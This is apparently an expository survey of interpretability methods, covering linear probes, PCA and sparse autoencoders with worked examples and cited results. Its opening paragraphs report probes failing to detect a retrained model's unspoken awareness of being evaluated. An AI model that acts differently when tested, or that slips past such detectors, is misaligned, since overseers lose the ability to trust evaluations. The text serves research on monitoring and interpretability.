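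They then tested ten linear probes. Four were difference-in-means directions between prompts describing a test and prompts describing ordinary use, and the other six came from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned being tested. They fitted all ten to the original model, then applied them to the retrained one before the symbol appeared. None reliably predicted whether it would. Yet one of the difference-in-means directions worked best for steering the model's behaviour towards or away from evaluation, so a direction can be useful for steering without being a reliable detector.

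The activations may still have contained the information. The probes had to transfer from one model to another, and from explicit statements about testing to subtler cues such as the style of an exam question. A probe trained on the § labels might have done better. But in practice no such symbol exists, so people who want to detect unspoken awareness have to train probes on cases where it is visible and hope that they transfer. The probes here failed to transfer, even though the model was responding to fairly obvious cues.

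## Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in a network's activations and orders them by how much the activations vary along them. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels. Researchers interpret a direction by looking at the inputs whose activations lie at its two extremes.

### From activations to components

The first step is to subtract the average activation μ from every activation, which centres the data on zero. The next is to compute the covariance matrix of the N activations:

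C = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C contains the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how pairs of units vary together. The last step is to find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that satisfy Cv = λv for some number λ. These directions are perpendicular, and λ is the variance along v. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the first principal component, or PC1, the one with the next largest is PC2, and so on.

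We can rebuild an activation approximately from its first k components:

ĥ = μ + Σⱼ [vⱼ · (h − μ)] vⱼ

where the sum runs over j from 1 to k. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which *RePack then Refine* (2025) uses to justify compressing the features of a vision model, guarantees that no other k directions give a smaller average squared error. The error that remains is the total variance of the components left out. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate code, and *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that a basic linear one learns essentially the same representation as PCA.

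The theorem is only about squared error. It doesn't imply that a component means anything, or that the network's output depends on it.

### Variance and importance

Suppose each input to the small network from earlier is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The unit h2 is 5 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 6.25. The unit h1 is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.1875. The two units vary independently, so they are the principal components. PC1 is h2, which accounts for 97% of the variance but has no effect on the output.

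If we keep only PC1, h1 takes its average value of 0.25 and the output is 0.75 for every input. If we keep only PC2, which has 3% of the variance, every output is exactly right.

The order of the components also depends on scale. If the network had stored x3 as 0.1·x3 instead of 5·x3, its output would be the same, but h1 would be PC1, with 98.7% of the variance. One could divide each unit by its standard deviation before running PCA, but then both units have a variance of 1 and PCA can't rank them. Dividing also treats the individual units as special, which is hard to justify in the residual stream. Ordinary PCA at least avoids that problem, because its components rotate with the space.

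### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features, A, B and C, along directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Exactly one of the three features is active at a time, always with strength 1, and all three are equally common. The average activation is then zero. The variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5 along the horizontal axis and (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5 along the vertical axis, and the covariance is zero. The variance is therefore 0.5 in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes is an equally valid choice of principal components.

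On a finite sample, PCA still returns a definite PC1, because some direction will have slightly more variance by chance. Unequal frequencies also break the tie, but they don't recover the features:

| Frequency of A, B, C | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Arbitrary |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.45 | A's direction |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.60 | B at one end, C at the other |

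In the last row, the network has three separate features, but PC1 looks like a single scale running from C to B, with A in the middle. PCA can't recover all three feature directions because it returns at most as many directions as there are units and makes them all perpendicular. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) gives this as a reason to use sparse autoencoders, which can recover all three because they also use the fact that few features are active at once.

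Two components reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the failure isn't in reconstruction. It can occur without superposition. Two independent features with equal variance on perpendicular axes also produce a tie, and PCA may return any rotation of those axes.

Components are often hard to interpret too. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) applied PCA to concepts in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then removed each of the top five components in turn and regenerated the images. For most components, removal didn't produce a coherent change in meaning across images.

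### Differences between contrasting prompts

PCA is more useful when a researcher controls what varies. In the small network, the researcher can take pairs of inputs that differ only in x1 and subtract one activation vector from the other. Both inputs in a pair produce the same h2, so h2 cancels. The differences vary only along h1, so PC1 is now the direction that affects the output.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models. To find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, they put statements into a prompt asking the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in each. They recorded the activation at the last token and ran PCA on the differences between pairs of these activations. They called PC1 the reading vector and scored a new text by the dot product of its activation with this vector. Between 5 and 128 statements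 were typically enough.

To find a direction for a behaviour such as honesty, we can subtract activations under a reference prompt from activations under a prompt that calls for the behaviour, reverse the sign of every other difference, and run PCA. We reverse the signs because PCA starts by subtracting the average. Suppose every difference is 2 along the honesty direction and randomly 0.5 or −0.5 along an unrelated one. Subtracting the average removes the 2, so PC1 is the unrelated direction. If we first reverse half the signs, the variance is about 4 along the honesty direction and 0.25 along the other, so PC1 is the honesty direction. If we know which member of each pair is honest, we could instead average the original differences, which gives the difference-in-means direction without PCA. PCA is more helpful when the order within pairs is unknown.

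The procedure still needs some labels. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so PCA doesn't determine which end means "true". Zou and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

They tested the reading vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, an open language model from Meta. The ranges cover results from three sources of statements for the reading vector.

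| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most probable answer | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Ask the model how truthful each answer is | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| Reading vector | 55.0–58.9% | 49.6–54.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and often knowingly give answers that conflict with it. Their results show a direction that predicts correct answers and transfers between datasets. But picking the most probable answer is a weak baseline, since an answer can be probable because people often repeat it. Asking the model directly closes more than half of the average gap between that baseline and the reading vector, and for the 13B model it does about as well as the reading vector. Zou and colleagues say such readings are evidence only of correlation.

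### Fewer dimensions and simple shapes

PCA can also make a probe less prone to overfitting when labels are scarce. If we first project activations with 5,000 dimensions onto 50 components, the probe has only 50 weights to fit, and choosing the components uses no labels. But the projection can discard information about the property if it lies in a direction with little variance. If we keep only PC1 in the small network, the best possible accuracy for x1 falls from 75% to 50%, which is chance.

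It is worth checking how the result changes with the number of components, because the largest components may not be the ones that matter for a particular purpose. *RePack then Refine* found that the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at around 32 for its vision features, and tested the compressed features separately with a linear probe. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) rebuilt activations from between 1 and 50 components and compared each version with human judgements of similarity.

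PCA is also useful for plotting. Researchers colour the patches of an image by their first three components to see whether a vision transformer separates objects, as *Masked Completion via Structured Diffusion with White-Box Transformers* (2024) describes. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) plotted the activations of four vision models for 85,000 photographs. After the models were trained on a dataset designed to match human judgements, animals and food were clearly separate from things like furniture and clothing, and the first 5 to 15 components explained more of the variance.

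Some of the clearest plots come from networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. If a network places these numbers evenly around a circle, two components capture the whole circle, however many dimensions the layer has. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), structure in the first two components helped earlier researchers hypothesise the full algorithm for modular addition. The paper also describes a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components of its vectors for proton numbers showed periodic patterns and a split between even and odd numbers.

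Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a variance of 0.5 in every direction, as do the three features in the plane. PCA uses only the mean and covariance, so it returns the same plane for both. One has to plot the points to see whether they form a circle or three separate clusters.

### Components dominated by a few tokens

In language models, a few extreme activation values often determine PC1. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition of massive activations: the largest value in a layer exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. They occur in a few fixed dimensions and on particular types of token, which then act as attention sinks.

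Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so rare extreme values add a lot to it. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in one dimension and every other token has 0 there, that dimension has a variance of 9,900. Even with 4,000 other dimensions that each have a variance of 1, it accounts for 71% of the total variance.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models they studied. They also tested the component's effect by fixing its strength at either its overall average or its average for each token position. The table shows some of their results. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

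| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first token left out | Loss, unchanged | Loss, overall average | Loss, position average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Unlike h2 in the small network, PC1 clearly affects the output. But GPT-2 and Llama perform equally well when its value at each token is replaced by the average for that position, so the large value has to be present but doesn't seem to represent what the text says. Consistent with this, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the activation of the token with the large value kept nearly the same length and direction across inputs and later layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position average restores only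 part of the lost performance, probably because extreme values also occur at positions that vary from text to text.

Delisle and Tan also used PC1 to predict the model's uncertainty about the next token. In eight models, PC1 explained 2% to 6% of the variation, while the rest of the activation explained 60% to 78%. There are exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 explained 32% of the variation in surprisal (how improbable the model finds a token) and the rest of the activation explained 19%.

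Leaving out the first token solves the problem for GPT-2 and Llama but not for Pythia or Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share of the variance falls from 77% to 67% without the first token, and to 15% without any special tokens. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 5% of the variance in the initial word vectors, 93% in layer 4 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the same model, it holds about 4% to 5% throughout, so the high share comes from training. Vision transformers can have the same problem, since PC1 held 96% of the variance among image patches in DINOv2. A claim that "PCA explains 97% of the variance" may therefore describe one token in each text.

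### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce regular patterns from data that contain none. Take a random walk, where each point is the previous one plus a random step, in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that component k of a long walk holds a share of the variance equal to

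6 / (π²k²)

In a high-dimensional random walk, PC1 explains 61% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%. The walk's position along component k follows a cosine wave, cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n is the total number of steps. PC1 is half a wave and PC2 is a full one, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth arc. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these predictions.

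Plots of how a network's weights change during training often show most of the variance in two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances for ResNet-50 resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. The same caution should apply to plots of one token's activation across layers, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream, and even unrelated updates of similar size would tend to trace an arc.

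Smooth data can have the same effect without being a random walk. *From Neurons to Neutrons* summarises work by the neuroscientist Shinn on "phantom oscillations", which can arise from noise, smoothness over time or space, or small shifts between observations. Each component typically has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. Dyer and Kording's (2023) commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warns that a pattern that looks simple and intuitive can still mislead.

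The clock example isn't conclusive either. It looks different because its two components have the same frequency and equal variance, but a long random walk that ends where it began also traces a circle in its first two components. A better check is to run PCA on artificial data that are equally smooth but otherwise random, and see whether the same shape appears.

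## Sparse autoencoders

Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder can learn a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions, and those directions can be at any angle to each other. Many such dictionaries could reconstruct the activations equally well, so training favours the ones that need only a few directions at a time. Barez and colleagues trace the method back to research on sparse coding in the 1990s.

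### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on saved activations from the network they want to study, whose own weights stay fixed. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of latent strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = b + Dz

Here W and D are matrices, and c and b are vectors of constants. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so ĥ is b plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises the average of

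loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

Each latent also has a row in W, which can point in a different direction from its column in D. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat the row as a filter and the column as a pattern. The row detects the feature, so it may include parts that only cancel disturbances. The column is what the latent adds to the activation, so they treat the columns of D as the feature directions.

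Three numbers describe a trained autoencoder. Its width is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − μ‖²)

where μ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

If a few massive activations hold most of the variance, a dictionary can achieve high explained variance by reconstructing little else. The experiments in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) exclude the marker token that opens each text and any activation more than ten times the reference length. Shi and colleagues also point out that squared error weights a direction by its variance, which can differ from its effect on the model's behaviour. The unit h2 in the small network is an extreme case of this difference.

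### Recovering the three features

The layer in the PCA example has features A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), exactly one of which is active at a time. Suppose an autoencoder for this layer has three latents, each with a different feature as both its encoder row and its decoder column, and that b and c are zero.

For the activation (1, 0), the dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so z = (1, 0, 0) and the decoder returns A exactly. It reconstructs B and C exactly in the same way. The width is 3, L0 is 1 and the explained variance is 100%. This works regardless of how common each feature is, whereas unequal frequencies changed PCA's result.

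PCA also rebuilds every point, so reconstruction alone doesn't favour the true features, but the penalty does. Suppose another dictionary has four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. It can rebuild A with one latent at strength 1, but B and C each need two latents, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87. The total strength per point averages 1.24, compared with 1 for the feature dictionary. No dictionary that rebuilds every point can average below 1, because the activations and the directions all have length 1.

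The solution relies on the features being sparse. If A and B are active together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with A and B are both 0.5, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which is half the activation.

### Shrinkage and how newer versions avoid it

The L1 penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is active with strength s, and its latent, with activation z, already has the right direction. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 for a feature of strength 1, 0.1 for a feature of strength 0.2, and 0 for any feature weaker than 0.1. Researchers used the L1 penalty anyway because L0, the number they want to lower, changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient.

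Scaling the strengths back up afterwards may not be enough. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty can also make the learned directions worse. Their Gated version computes separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first. Training it takes up to 1.5 times as much compute, so for a fair comparison they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents. In typical settings, the Gated version still needed only half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. In a blinded study, raters found latents from the two versions about equally interpretable.

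TopK removes the penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose L0 directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same width and L0, and about as well as Gated. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In large autoencoders, up to 90% of latents went dead, meaning they stopped activating during training, when no countermeasures were used. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and trained the dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, which left 7% dead in their largest autoencoder.

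A fixed k gives every token the same number of latents, even if some tokens need more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes keeping the largest strengths across a batch of tokens. Suppose k is 2, one token has strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and another has 2, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK drops the 3 and keeps the 0.3, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's latents no longer depend on which other texts are processed with it.

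*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, an encoder value of 0.2 becomes 0, and 0.9 stays at 0.9. An ordinary ReLU could impose the same cutoff only by subtracting 0.3 from every value, which would lower the 0.9 to 0.6. Training penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient at the jump. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than Gated and TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity.

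| Version | Which latents are active | Active latents per token | Does an L1 penalty shrink the strengths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Those with a positive encoder value | Varies | Yes |
| Gated | Those that a separate on-off step selects | Varies | No |
| TopK | The k strongest for the token | Always k | No |
| BatchTopK | The strongest across the batch | Varies, with an average of k | No |
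| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | Varies | No |

Avoiding shrinkage doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder finds the right directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite a test on artificial data where TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. They also note that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK but had mixed results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B.

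### Which version is standard in 2026

A "standard" sparse autoencoder still usually means one with ReLU and an L1 penalty. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it that way, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses the name for the L1 version, alongside the TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka variants.

Matryoshka autoencoders have nested groups of latents. The first group must reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two groups must reconstruct it together, and so on. According to *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), this makes the early latents general and the later ones more specific.

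Researchers now mostly use the newer versions, and many download ready-made dictionaries instead of training their own. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) lists Gemma Scope, the collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, as JumpReLU, and Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope as TopK. Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, combines JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

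Outperforming only the ReLU version with an L1 penalty is therefore weak evidence that a new method improves on existing ones, because researchers had already improved on that version by 2024. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* sets a better example by including the ReLU version, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka with BatchTopK in its experiments. Papers agree less on how much training data to use. That paper uses 500 million tokens by default, while *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses 73.7 million for dictionaries of similar width.

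### Labelling latents

A trained latent has a direction but no name. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, labelled theirs with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. Run the network on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the latent's strength at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
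2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activation, and show GPT-4 five of them with the strengths marked.
3. Ask GPT-4 to describe what activates the latent.
4. Give the description to GPT-3.5, and have it predict the strength at each token of ten other fragments, five with strong activation and five chosen at random.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, which is the latent's score.

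These are the results for the first five latents in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

A low score can mean that the latent responds to several unrelated things, that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that GPT-3.5 made poor predictions from a good description.

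A high score can be misleading too. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still scored well. That description has good recall because it covers every text that activates the latent, but poor precision because it also covers many texts that don't. Testing it on texts such as "stop at the lights" would reveal the error, but random fragments rarely contain such cases. The problem gets worse as larger dictionaries produce more specific latents.

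Newer tests often leave out activation strength. In SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a language model writes a description of a latent and then predicts which new texts activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Labels can also come from people. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag what they post. They matched latents to tags such as "baseball", using a score that requires both good precision and recall. This avoids errors by a language model, but it can only find concepts that somebody has tagged.

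All these labels describe what activates a latent, not how the latent affects the network. As with a probe's accuracy, even a perfect score for a label doesn't show that the network uses what the latent represents.

### Early tests against PCA, ICA and neurons

Cunningham and colleagues used their scores to compare sparse autoencoders with other ways of choosing directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The alternatives were PCA, random directions, the individual coordinates of the residual stream, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data's distribution is least like a bell curve. They scored 150 directions from each method.

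The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were comparable to ICA, the best of the alternatives, and in the final layer they were barely better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in late layers, but also that a late latent may be easier to describe by its effect on the output, which GPT-4 had no access to. The individual coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected in a space without a privileged basis.

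Latents might be easier to describe than PCA components because each latent is active on few tokens, while a PCA component is positive on about half of them. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the strongest few PCA or ICA components active on each token, matching the average number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder. This reduced the difference in interpretability only slightly. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions also scored about as well as larger ones. The benefit for interpretability therefore seems to come more from sparsity than from extra directions.

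The comparison with ICA was less even. In an online discussion of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of the researchers said that they had fitted ICA on 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders because their ICA implementation was slow. More data might have improved ICA's scores.

In MLP layers, the autoencoders also found many directions that were more interpretable than individual neurons, but a large number of latents never activated.

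A second test measured effects on the output. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on sentences like this and on versions with a different name, then changed latents in the first run to their values in the second. They did the same with PCA components, using the same search procedure to decide which to change first. Changing latents brought the predictions closer to those for the second version than changing the same number of PCA components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA. However, the sparsest dictionaries could never get as close to the target predictions, because they captured less of the activation.

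### Claude 3 Sonnet

Early work applied sparse autoencoders to small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty. In each one, on average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

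| Width | Dead latents | Living latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

An eightfold increase in width from the second dictionary to the third therefore gave only about four times as many living latents.

Many latents responded to a concept in very different forms. The best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not to misspellings in ordinary English.

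Changing these latents altered the model's behaviour as expected. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed strength, the model described itself as the bridge. Raising the code-error latent made the model report an error in correct code, and setting that latent to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug.

To measure how closely a latent matches its description, they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate activating texts from 0 to 3. For the four latents they tested this way, the texts with the strongest activation fitted the descriptions very well, while weaker activation was less specific. The bridge latent, for example, responds weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco. It was harder to test whether a latent activates on every text that fits its description.

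Most latents did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. In an automated comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, the latents were significantly more interpretable on average.

These results show that interpretable latents with predictable effects exist in a large model. They don't establish that the latents are the network's own features or that the dictionary is complete. Templeton and colleagues think that they may be orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take more compute than training Claude did.

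### Editing a latent and keeping the error

A sparse autoencoder almost never rebuilds an activation perfectly. The reconstruction error is e = h − ĥ, so the original activation is h = b + Dz + e. To test what a latent does, a researcher changes the strengths from z to z′ and runs the rest of the network. One way to do this is to replace the activation with the new reconstruction:

h′ = b + Dz′

But this also deletes e, so any change in the output mixes the effect of the edit with damage from the reconstruction. The alternative is to add the error back:

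h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Now only the edited latents change the activation, and if z′ equals z, the activation stays exactly as it was.

We can see the difference in the small network at (0, 0, 1), where the hidden units have values 1 and 5 and the output is 0. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each hidden unit and shrinks both strengths by 0.1. Then z = (0.9, 4.9) and e = (0.1, 0.1).

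| Edit | Output without e | Output with e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 |
| Set the latent for h2 to 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Set the latent for h1 to 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, replacing the activation raises the output from 0 to 0.1. This rise is not an effect of h2, because it also occurs in the first row, where there is no edit. Adding e back removes the rise, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of h2.

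The last row shows a limitation of keeping the error. Setting h1 itself to zero would raise the output to 1, but the error-preserving edit raises it only to 0.9. The missing 0.1 of h1 is in e, which the edit leaves unchanged. An error-preserving edit can therefore understate a feature's importance if the dictionary captures the feature only partly.

Another option is to leave out e in both runs and compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. In the small network, this also gives zero for h2 and 0.9 for h1. In a deeper network, however, the later layers would receive an inaccurate activation in both runs and might respond to the edit differently than they normally would.

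The damage can be large in real models. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from the 16-million-latent autoencoder raised its loss to the level Gao and colleagues would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet the same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure called loss recovered, which compares the damage with that from setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well.

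An edit can produce activations that never occur naturally, even when it preserves the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues kept the error in their steering experiments but usually had to push latents beyond their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related latents are normally active together and they changed only one. Values around 100 times the observed maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as repeating one token indefinitely.

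An edit may also work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combined a component that tracked a concept but had no connection to the output with a normally inactive component that could change the output. Replacing the value along this direction with the value from another input carried the first component's signal into the second and changed the answer, although the unedited network didn't use that direction to produce its answer.

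## Whether dictionary latents are the network's own features

Many researchers hope to use sparse autoencoders to list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that it will never lie, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. That would require the latents to be the network's own features and not just a convenient way to describe its activations. The usual argument that they are has three premises:

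1. The dictionary rebuilds the network's activations accurately from a few latents at a time.
2. Its latents are readable, meaning that a short description predicts which texts activate them.
3. A dictionary could do both only if its directions were the network's features.
4. So the dictionary has found the network's features.

### What the scores leave out

The evidence for premise 1 is usually explained variance, which massive activations can inflate. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of the variance lies along the first principal component, and the autoencoders failed to explain 33% of what lies outside it.

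To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtracted PC1 before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% on Qwen, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% on their other models.

Premise 2 has a different weakness. A latent's description comes from texts that activate it, so it may not reveal which texts the latent misses. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies one cause of such gaps. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" along a direction g and "lion" along a perpendicular direction l, both of length 1. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation is g for "lamp" and g + l for "lion". Two different dictionaries can rebuild both exactly:

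| Dictionary | Latents active on "lamp" | Latents active on "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| g and l | g at strength 1 | g at 1 and l at 1 |
| g and (g + l)/√2 | g at strength 1 | (g + l)/√2 at 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses only one latent for "lion", with a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2, so training for sparsity favours it. Its first latent activates on "lamp" but not on "lion", because the "lion" latent has absorbed the information about the first letter. Every word that activates the first latent starts with L, so the description "starts with L" looks right. But if a researcher deletes this latent to remove the network's information about first letters, the "lion" latent still carries that information for "lion".

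Absorption is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that more training data doesn't reliably reduce it. In a related effect called splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. According to Paulo and Belrose, Leask and colleagues found that a second autoencoder could also break latents down into more specific ones. So the latents depend partly on the dictionary's width, and it isn't clear that any width is the right one.

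Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents miss relevant texts. They showed a language model 15 examples that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar texts, and calculated the share that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity. In a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had a readability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

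Poor imitations by the language model don't seem to explain the misses. People judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the latent. Still, only 6% of the readable latents failed to activate on half or more of the new texts. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in this size range.

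Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. But *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, width made little difference and the number of active latents mattered more. The paper measured sensitivity by checking which latents stayed active when texts were paraphrased. For rare latents, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 with 32 active latents per token to 0.497 with 128, even though reconstruction improved. The widest dictionary tested had only 12,288 latents, so these findings on width don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones.

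The cause seems to be TopK's cutoff between the latents it keeps and those it discards. A small change in wording can push an active latent below this cutoff. Latents closest to the cutoff switched off in 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues then trained autoencoders to keep active latents ranked above their nearest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction. Some of the remaining misses may be correct, since a latent that represents a particular wording should switch off when that wording changes.

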